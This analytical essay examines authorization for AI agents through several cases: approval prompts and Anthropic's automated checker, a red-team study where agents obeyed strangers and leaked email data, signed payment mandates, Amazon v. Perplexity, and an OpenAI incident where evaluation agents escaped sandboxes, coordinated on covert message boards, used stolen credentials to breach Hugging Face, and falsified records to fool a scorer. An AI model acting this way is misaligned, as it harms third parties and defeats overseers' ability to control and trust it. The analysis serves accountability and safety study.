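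The paper gives no numbers and no method for choosing α. A simple method is to compare the expected gain from acting with the expected loss. Suppose an action saves B if it is authorized and loses L if it is not. If *p* is the probability that it is authorized, acting is worthwhile on average only when *p*B is at least (1 − *p*)L, or when *p* is at least L/(L + B). The table applies this to an agent in PocketOS's position, using invented figures in which each action would save an engineer ten minutes.

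| Action | Semantic | Evidentiary | Procedural | Institutional | All four | Loss if unauthorized | Confidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an error log | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 10 minutes | 0.50 | Act |
| Restart a test server | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 90 minutes | 0.90 | Act |
| Delete a storage volume | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 1,000 hours | 0.9998 | Do not act |

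Multiplying the four probabilities assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably fail several at once. But the results don't depend on this assumption. The chance of passing all four tests can't exceed the lowest of the four probabilities, so for the deletion it is at most 0.05. For the restart, the chances of failing each test add up to 0.08, so the chance of passing all four is at least 0.92.

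The deletion would fail the rule even if the agent had much better grounds for it. With 0.99 on every test, the combined figure would be 0.96, well short of 0.9998. Reaching 0.9998 would require each test to be wrong only about once in 24,000 times, so in practice a rule like this reserves such deletions for people.

The formula is only as good as the severity score, though. If the confession is accurate, the agent mistook the volume for a staging volume. Losing one of those might waste an hour of a colleague's time, which lowers the required confidence to 0.86. An agent that gave itself 0.97 on each test would have a combined score of 0.89 and go ahead. A single false belief about what the volume contained would be enough for the most destructive command of the day to meet the threshold.

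So the agent should not set the severity score for its own actions. PocketOS could have marked the live volume as critical in a place the agent could not edit, and Railway could have raised the score of any volume that a running service was using. Someone also has to judge whether an action passes the four tests, and the semantic test is often a matter of interpretation. An instruction to fix a credential problem plainly doesn't cover deleting a database, but reasonable engineers could disagree about whether it covers replacing the credential. Handing the judgment to a second AI model adds that model's mistakes. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that "authorized" here means only that an action complies with the organization's policy, which may be a bad one. A company in a hurry could set α low and then truthfully say that its agent never exceeded its authority.

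Checking actions one at a time would also miss some problems. Armesto and Kolb note that an institution may allow someone to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. At PocketOS, reading a configuration file and sending Railway a command might each have looked routine. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. It is most useful as a list of questions that a valid token does not settle.

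### What a click is worth

When an agent reaches the limit of what it is authorized to do, it is supposed to ask, and a person clicks to approve or refuse. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

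A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they evidently do read and object when asked about the work as a whole. Many have also reduced how often they are asked. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing permissions, almost all broad enough to let the agent run practically anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. Some of this may be a considered choice. The Greek Courier (2026), reprinting an earlier Anthropic study, cautions that experienced users may simply be configuring the product to suit their preference for independence.

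Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know the study was measuring their response to it. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after fifty or more requests. A separate AI model that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands. In 110 cases, neither the tester nor the model stopped the command.

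The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, and people protecting their own company might look more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts. But even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would still be approved.

If people approve 97 percent of ordinary commands and 86 percent of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97/0.86, or about 1.1. Someone who was 95 percent sure that a command was safe should be about 95.5 percent sure after an approval. The two percentages come from different groups of people, so the calculation is approximate, but the effect is far too small to justify deleting a volume. A refusal is much stronger evidence, because people refuse dangerous commands more than four times as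 often as ordinary ones.

Clicking to approve an action may still make a person responsible for it under the company's rules or its contract with the vendor. But the click is poor evidence that the person knowingly permitted the action, especially late in a long session. A company that assigns blame based on such clicks will create moral crumple zones. Asking users fewer, larger questions would probably work better, since they do reject some plans. The signed purchase mandates under development for shopping agents are one attempt at this.

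Anthropic has automated most of the approvals. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic check in March, and in August the company made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence its decision. It is supposed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This is an attempt to judge authorization as well as access, and it is meant to block conduct much like that at PocketOS. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, for example, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

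The check failed on 17 percent of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user's consent covered it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the model took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. This is the semantic test again, and Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

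When the checking model wrongly approves something, it is unclear who has approved it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and punished, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the system around it assigns responsibility to someone. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That is sensible, but it assumes that the user can see such a change coming, and Crane's agent was doing a routine task in staging.

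### Agents that obey strangers

An approval prompt goes to someone entitled to answer it, but agents that read email and chat also receive requests from people who have no authority over them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six such agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, long-term memory, the ability to run commands and access to the chat service Discord. The agents also handled email. Each had an owner who had configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

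The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as the request did not look harmful. They listed and transferred files and ran commands for people their owners had never mentioned. One researcher accused an agent called Ash of a privacy breach, said that time was running out and asked for a table of all recent emails. Ash supplied the sender and subject of 124 messages and later the full text of nine of them. Most of the 124 had nothing to do with the researcher.

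In another test, an agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number contained in an email. When the non-owner asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. It seems to have responded to how the request was worded without checking whether the person was entitled to the contents. When a non-owner wanted Ash to delete a secret, Ash asked that same person to confirm, then wiped its own email setup. The message was still on the email provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall everything.

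The agents did refuse some requests. They would not hand over their configuration files, and one became suspicious of a stranger who wanted to meet its owner, though it gave away the owner's private email address. The study cannot establish how often agents fail in this way, because the researchers were looking for failures and the software was at an early stage. They set out to show that such failures can happen in a realistic setting, which requires only one example.

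Unlike the agent at PocketOS, which acted without a request, the agents in the email cases were asked to act and had the access they needed to comply, but the institutional test was missing. An agent cannot apply that test from a name on a chat screen, so the system has to verify who is asking and tell the agent what that person may order. Ash obtained a confirmation before wiping its email, but that confirmation did not authorize the deletion because it came from the wrong person.

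## Agents that shop: whose permission counts

When a shop receives an order from an AI agent, the card number is valid, but nothing in the order shows whether the cardholder wanted this purchase. Railway was in a similar position when the deletion command arrived. According to the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Google designed AP2 to replace that assumption with a digitally signed record of what the user allowed. A digital signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

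### Signed mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* sets out the current version, 0.2, in which a signed permission is called a mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy certain goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. Either can be closed, covering one exact purchase, or open, listing conditions a future purchase must meet. FARIGATE, a vendor of mandate-checking software, points out that articles about version 0.1 use the older names Intent, Cart and Payment Mandate.

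When the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs a statement of the basket's contents and price. The agent then drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Each contains a fingerprint of the shop's statement, so nobody can later attach either mandate to a different basket. The buyer sees both mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by software with no language model in it, and signs them. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the buyer's card details. The provider checks the mandate and releases a payment credential, which the agent gives to the shop with the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the credential covers this purchase. The shop and the processor each send back a receipt.

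A buyer who will be absent signs open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key, so a different program could not use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. It must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one. This rule is meant to stop an agent with permission to buy one pair of shoes from buying five.

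| Mandate (buyer absent) | Contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Conditions on the goods | Buyer | Shop |
| Open Payment | Conditions on the payment | Buyer | Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part |
| Closed Checkout | The exact basket | Agent | Shop |
| Closed Payment | The exact payment for that basket | Agent | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |

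An open mandate resembles a signed delegation envelope for a single errand, but it avoids one of the envelope's weaknesses, the need for somebody to judge whether an action falls inside it. Under AP2, conventional code at the shop and the credential provider checks the purchase against the conditions, and the agent does not decide the result. The designers treat the agent itself as a potential attacker.

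However, AP2 lets a shop accept a mandate without any key belonging to the buyer if the agent's provider is on a list of trusted companies. The mandate is then only as reliable as the provider's way of asking for the buyer's consent. One company may also play several or all of the roles, so the firm whose agent made a mistake could be the one that ran the consent screen.

### The wrong shoes

A runner who takes a size 9 asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to $200. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair of running shoes at no more than $200, but doesn't include her size. She reads them on the trusted surface, signs them and goes to bed. At 3 a.m. the agent finds a pair for $190 in size 8, on final sale with no returns. The shop signs the basket and the agent signs the closed mandates. The shop's software confirms that these are running shoes, the credential provider's software confirms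 that $190 is within the limit, and the purchase goes through.

The signatures show that she, or a provider vouching for her, approved those conditions before the purchase, that the agent she named chose this pair, and that the shop offered it on exactly these terms. Nobody can change the price or the returns policy afterwards without invalidating a signature. If the shoes had cost $240, the same records would have shown that the agent had exceeded its permission and that a company that should have caught this had not.

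The signatures do not prove that she understood what she had left open. A person reading "running shoes, up to $200" may not notice that the size is missing, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. The signatures also don't prove that she wanted these shoes, which she plainly did not, or show whose mistake it was. Perhaps she told the agent her size and it left the size out of the draft, or perhaps she never mentioned it. The mandates would be identical in both cases, because AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. Only the conversation between them would show which happened, and the agent's provider probably holds the log.

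AP2 allows new kinds of conditions, so a mandate could specify size 9, and the shop's software would then have to reject the size 8 pair. That would fix this case, but people discover many of their requirements only when something violates them. If she had been present, the screen would have shown "size 8, final sale" before she signed. She might still have missed it, but her signature would have been much better evidence against her.

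AP2 does not move money, as the payments company Eco explains, and it leaves disputes to others. Existing rules on cards and consumer sales therefore determine who bears the loss. In the United States, that is probably the runner. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and she had authorized the agent to spend up to $200. She could also dispute the charge if the shop had not delivered the goods as agreed, but it delivered the exact pair in the signed basket. No general federal rule requires a web shop to take back non-defective goods because the buyer dislikes them.

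In Britain and the European Union, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and a shop cannot remove that right by calling the goods non-refundable. There, she should get her $190 back, though she might have to pay the return postage. Where she lives therefore affects the outcome more than anything the signatures prove.

In either place she might blame the agent's provider. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects such claims to allege a defective design, missing safeguards or a failure to warn. A contract between the provider and a shop would not bind her. But few people would sue over $190, so in practice the provider would answer for the mistake only if it chose to, or if enough customers had the same problem to interest a regulator.

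### Amazon v. Perplexity

The shop that sold the shoes was willing to deal with an agent, but Amazon was not. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop in the user's own Amazon account. The browser runs on the user's computer, and the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that the assistant uses the same links and buttons a person would, so the shop does not have to provide anything special. Under AP2, by contrast, the purchase cannot go ahead until the shop has signed the basket.

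Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay out of the parts of the site that need a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's assistant, Comet, did neither. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), complained that Perplexity had passed Comet off as Google's Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded the block. An earlier Perplexity service had placed orders through the company's own Amazon accounts, and Kaba says the company agreed in late 2024 to keep its agents out of the store until it reached terms with Amazon.

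Kaba gave two more reasons for keeping the assistant out. It might miss the best price or the option of adding an item to an existing delivery, and security researchers had shown that attackers could trick Comet into stealing its user's data. In the lawsuit that followed in November, Amazon compared Perplexity to an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick" (MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025).

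Perplexity answered that the customer was the one shopping. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Amazon replied that Perplexity had itself described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper, which is more than filling in a form. Perplexity also suggested that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, as quoted by Country News.

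Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably win. She wrote that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and to delete the customer data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order on March 16, the day before it was due to take effect.

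On August 4 a three-judge panel threw out the order. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the panel read as meaning a person, and it held that the assistant is a tool. The user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser communicated with them and Perplexity's servers did not. Amazon had relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that had kept using Facebook's site after being told to stop. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, explains that the court in that case had concentrated on authorization and assumed that Power Ventures was the one with access. The claim under California's similar law failed for the same reason as the federal claim.

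On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. Comet can therefore keep shopping while the lawsuit continues in the district court. The rulings so far concern only a preliminary injunction, so Amazon could still win on other grounds.

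### Who acted, and who may object

The panel's reading suits a criminal statute. WSGR, another law firm, notes that courts resolve doubts about such laws in the defendant's favor, and that a ruling for Amazon could have made ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The EFF, a digital rights group whose brief the panel relied on for its account of the technology, adds that companies have long used the Act to threaten people who merely build tools for visiting websites.

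The ruling is less convincing as an account of who was in control. A user who asks for running shoes chooses the task, but Perplexity's servers determine where the assistant clicks. The user could stop the assistant at any time, but only Perplexity could make it identify itself to Amazon. The panel said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could escape liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort, the law of civil wrongs. It also tied its holding to Comet's design. If an agent ran on its maker's servers and contacted Amazon from there, that might well count as access by the maker, even if the agent bought the same shoes for the same person.

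The ruling also leaves customers exposed, because the panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, who might now face Amazon's claims themselves. Amazon is unlikely to sue its customers, but it could close their accounts. Contract claims can also succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray cites the example of hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ under the anti-hacking law in 2022, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

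Judge Chesney thought that Perplexity needed permission from both the user and Amazon, but the appeals panel thought that it needed neither under this law, because it had not accessed anything. Neither court held that the user's permission could replace Amazon's. A signed mandate would have made no difference, since nobody disputed that the users had agreed.

A single purchase may need several permissions. The account holder must allow the use of the account, and the cardholder, who may be a parent or an employer, must allow the spending. The shop must agree to the sale and perhaps to the agent's presence. None of them can give permission on another's behalf, just as the engineer in the payroll case could not agree to the shutdown for the customer. AP2 collects some of these permissions in one place. But a shop that signs a basket has agreed only to sell what is in it, and it may still object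 to an agent that read three years of order history while shopping.

Not every objection to shopping agents should count as a veto. A shop might block agents because they are easy to hijack or because they ignore advertisements, and the same block would work in either case.

### The "Delegation Rights" proposal

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) try to separate the two motives. They start from something the user may already do by hand, such as ordering shoes, and ask who should decide whether she may have software do it for her. A delegation right is an account holder's authority to appoint an automated proxy that acts in her name. She can revoke the appointment at any time, and the proxy can never do more than she could herself.

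Zhang and Xu argue that if the shop can exclude agents at will, an agent company has little bargaining power once it has paid to adapt its product to the shop's site. Expecting this, the company invests too little, a problem economists call hold-up. Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the Shapley value, a formula that gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join.

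Suppose, using invented figures, that users, an agent company and a shop can together create $12 million of value, but only after the agent company has spent $4.2 million on adapting its agent. If the shop can block the agent, they create no value unless all three take part, and the formula gives each $4 million. The agent company would lose $200,000, so it doesn't start the project. Now suppose the shop may not block the agent, and the users and the agent company could create $6 million even without the shop's cooperation. The formula then gives the users and the agent company $5 million each and the shop $2 million. The agent company's share now exceeds its spending, so the project goes ahead.

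But a free right to delegate can leave an agent's maker with too little reason to pay for security. Suppose an agent will cause $3 million of harm through fraud and leaked data unless its maker spends $500,000 on security, and the maker would bear only $300,000 of that harm. The maker will skip the security and leave other people to bear the remaining $2.7 million. Zhang and Xu therefore propose "certified delegation", under which a shop may refuse any agent that doesn't meet a standard others can verify. The maker would then have to pay for the security, but would still come out $300,000 ahead.

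This divides responsibilities among the three parties. The account holder authorizes the agent and can withdraw that authority. The agent provider must keep the agent within its scope, collect no more data than the task needs, respect limits on traffic and leave records others can audit. The platform keeps control of its systems and may turn away any agent that fails the standard, but may not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated.

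Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, both sides in the Amazon case would have to give something up. Amazon could not enforce its ban on agents in logged-in accounts against a certified agent. If Kaba is right that Comet evaded Amazon's blocks, Comet would not qualify while it did so, because the proposal excludes agents that get around access controls.

But the shop and its other customers would lose the right to refuse a risk that falls on them. A certificate describes an agent as it was when tested, but what an agent does also depends on what it reads. Text hidden on a product page could make a well-behaved agent steal, and the maker may change the underlying model the week after the test. Zhang and Xu answer that an agent that stops complying loses its protection. This helps somewhat, but the shop may learn of the failure only from the losses.

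The standard is also hard to set. In the invented example, the agent company can afford up to $800,000 for certification. A standard that cost more to meet would keep the company out just as a block would, so a large shop with influence over the standard could get its veto back. A laxer standard would leave other people bearing $2.7 million of the harm. Zhang and Xu's simulations use illustrative figures and do not estimate any real dispute, so they cannot show how strict the standard should be. Zhang and Xu accept that the platform should keep control where the risks to privacy, identity or third parties outweigh the gains from delegation. By that test, certified delegation is easier to defend for buying shoes, where the worst outcome is often a bad purchase, than for an account full of other people's messages. It would also be easier to defend if certified providers had to pay for the harm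 their agents did to the shop and its customers, since those who bore the risk would then have someone to claim from.

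## The Hugging Face breach: what OpenAI's staff knew and decided

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike Amazon, which knew whose agent was shopping in its store, Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were, and it contacted the FBI, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI did not find out that the agents were its own until July 20. It was both the developer and the deployer, since it had built the models, given them their task and run them on its own computers. At PocketOS, four companies could argue over who should have prevented the deletion. In this case, the people who had seen warning signs and the people who could have stopped the agents all worked for OpenAI, but they were often different people.

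Most of what is known about the staff comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and a shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its two investigators and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined what the agents did, but the agreed scope did not include how OpenAI's staff responded, so on that subject OpenAI is describing its own conduct.

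### A test with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep their actions from affecting outside systems. They had no direct internet access but could install software from a package store that OpenAI hosted internally.

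About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be unusually persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up and often looked for ways to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 percent were among those 198.

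According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, without attacking Hugging Face.

### The warnings

On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but others replied, and the store became a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the store to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the internet access. OpenAI has not said who was on the team, whom they told or whether they tried to stop it.

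On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gave themselves administrator access to the package store. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. The breach happened two weeks later. These events are the warning signs in the title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

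Besides the security alarm, OpenAI's staff had learned that agents that were supposed to be isolated were talking to each other and reaching machines outside their sandboxes, which meant that the isolation had failed. A hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, so the staff may have taken this one for a side effect of the test working properly, but OpenAI doesn't explain why they thought the run could continue.

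Late on July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the package store. Responders investigating the next day found that someone or something had taken control of it with administrator privileges. They shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and brought a rebuilt store online. OpenAI writes that the response's leaders did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet the staff on call had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

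The rebuild also erased the messages, which OpenAI calls a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, instead lists clearing the message board among OpenAI's fixes. That may be loose wording, but the difference matters because clearing the board deliberately would mean OpenAI knew at the time that it existed.

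OpenAI approved a restart on July 7, and researchers launched tens of thousands of agents. The earliest runs METR examined began at about 9 p.m. UTC. Agents were on the internet again by 12:06 a.m.

The rebuild was not obviously careless as a software repair, since the agents got out the second time through a different weakness that nobody had known about. But a new package store could not undo the effects of training. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the internet were available, and its later review found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for using improvised channels to work together. The people leading the response might have asked whether the same agents would try again if they had known about the messages, but they did not.

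### From the restart to the admission

OpenAI reports nothing that its staff did about the agents between the restart and July 19.

| Date | Agents | Hugging Face | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Reach the internet and start a new message board | | |
| July 10 | Find and share 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed online | | |
| July 11–13 | Break into Hugging Face's production systems | Cuts off their access on July 13 | |
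| July 16 | | Discloses the breach | |
| July 17 | | | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| July 19 | Take administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | | Receive an alert and begin stopping the test |
| July 20 | | Confirms that the two companies' evidence matches | Tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | | | Admit it publicly |

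About 1,200 agents used the new message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, along with some private data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once. METR thinks an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. As far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI decided to end the attack.

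### What people had authorized

OpenAI's staff authorized the test, the restart and the use of the package store. They gave many of the agents the same credential for the store, and the agents used it to set up the first message board without having to break in. As at PocketOS, having access did not mean the agents were authorized to use it this way, because OpenAI had provided the credential only for installing software.

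Nobody authorized the attack. The instructions METR saw limited each agent to a specified weakness in its assigned target. Hugging Face had not consented, and its users had exposed their credentials by accident, which gave no one permission to use them.

OpenAI had also chosen to run the test with reduced safeguards because, as it explained in its July 21 admission (OpenAI, 2026), the test was meant to measure hacking ability. That is a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking requests, since the test could hardly run with them on, but a weaker reason to leave out the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI's public products give a model. In later experiments, those instructions and the software around them cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by as much as a hundredfold. They might also have lowered the test scores, so a tester could defend omitting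 them.

The same reason does not apply to monitoring, because a program that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not change the agent's score. OpenAI already had programs that read its models' written reasoning and flagged signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The agents with the fewest restrictions therefore worked without this kind of supervision. The only reason OpenAI has given is that its monitoring had concentrated on coding.

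### The record nobody read

The models write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI keeps the text. During the attack, some agents wrote that they had no permission for what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Another wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A third acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

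One agent did pause, reasoning that the task did not cover real damage to Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Ash, the agent that wiped its own email setup, had also acted on a confirmation from someone who had no right to give it, but in that case the confirmation came from a person.

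A few agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." But more than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined it. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, including one that wrote, "We can notify? No user," but none of them did.

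These quotations are better evidence than the confession at PocketOS, because the agents wrote them at the time and nobody had asked for an explanation. They contradict Fortune's statement in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", at least for some agents. They do not show how common such doubts were, because METR searched for them in only 10 to 30 transcripts and relied on AI models, which made mistakes, to read most of the material. The record of the agents' actions is also partly unreliable, because in at least 96 transcripts agents had falsified some of it while looking for ways to fool the scorer. METR found only small trials of such falsification, and the agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning.

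The record was invaluable to METR's investigators, but it didn't help Hugging Face during the attack because nobody was reading it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident to catch the same behavior it had found. Someone also has to act on an alert, and nobody acted on the one on June 27. Still, the estimate weakens any defense based on ignorance. The unread text shows that OpenAI had the warning in its own files and could have known about the attack, though not that anyone there did know.

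### "No human directed"

In its August 26 post, OpenAI describes the breach as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed." This is true as far as anyone knows. But control also includes the ability to intervene, and OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run in June or delayed the restart in July.

OpenAI partly concedes this. It writes in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which admits only that it was able to act sooner. In the post, the same sentence has "should have", and there OpenAI comes close to admitting fault. It appeals to hindsight in both versions. That is fair for the note of May 12, since a request for a missing file looks harmless, but less fair for June 27, when the staff on call already knew that the agents had broken their isolation.

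This is the problem of many hands, since nobody in this account plainly had both the knowledge and the power that blame requires. The team in May had seen the agents on the internet but may not have been able to stop them. The staff on call in June could at least have advised stopping the run, but they could not have known that the agents would attack another company. The leaders in July had the power but did not know about the messages. If an ordinary program had kept leaving its test environment and had then crashed a server, and its owners had restarted it without asking the colleagues who had seen it do so before, most people would say that the company had handled its warnings badly rather than call the result a responsibility gap.

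It is hard to judge how badly, because OpenAI has published far more of the agents' reasoning than of its staff's. It has not named the people who made these decisions or explained what they were thinking. The public record may also be incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also run a message board on a German wiki. Researchers inferred from the evidence that employees had probably found out and shut those agents down, and OpenAI apparently did not disclose the episode.

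Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition, lists the decisions that OpenAI's employees made, including how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume. It argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for them, because the nonprofit kept control of safety decisions when the company restructured. Holding the nonprofit responsible would at least identify a body that has to explain those decisions, whatever the lawsuits and official inquiries conclude.

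Other developers and testers have also seen agents exceed their limits. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had left their test environments and breached three organizations. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside partners testing its models had seen activity beyond the limits they had set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. If that rate held elsewhere and the runs were independent, a company that carried out 50 runs would have a 99 percent chance of at least one unauthorized action. The true rate must vary with the model and the test, and many such actions are presumably minor. But a company that launches tens of thousands of agents should expect some of them to exceed their permission, even though no human directs them to.

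### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in every evaluation and trial-and-error training run that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has tightened its sandboxes and limited their internet access. It is also training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. When it published the report, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

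The most important change for accountability is that OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the monitoring system's most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

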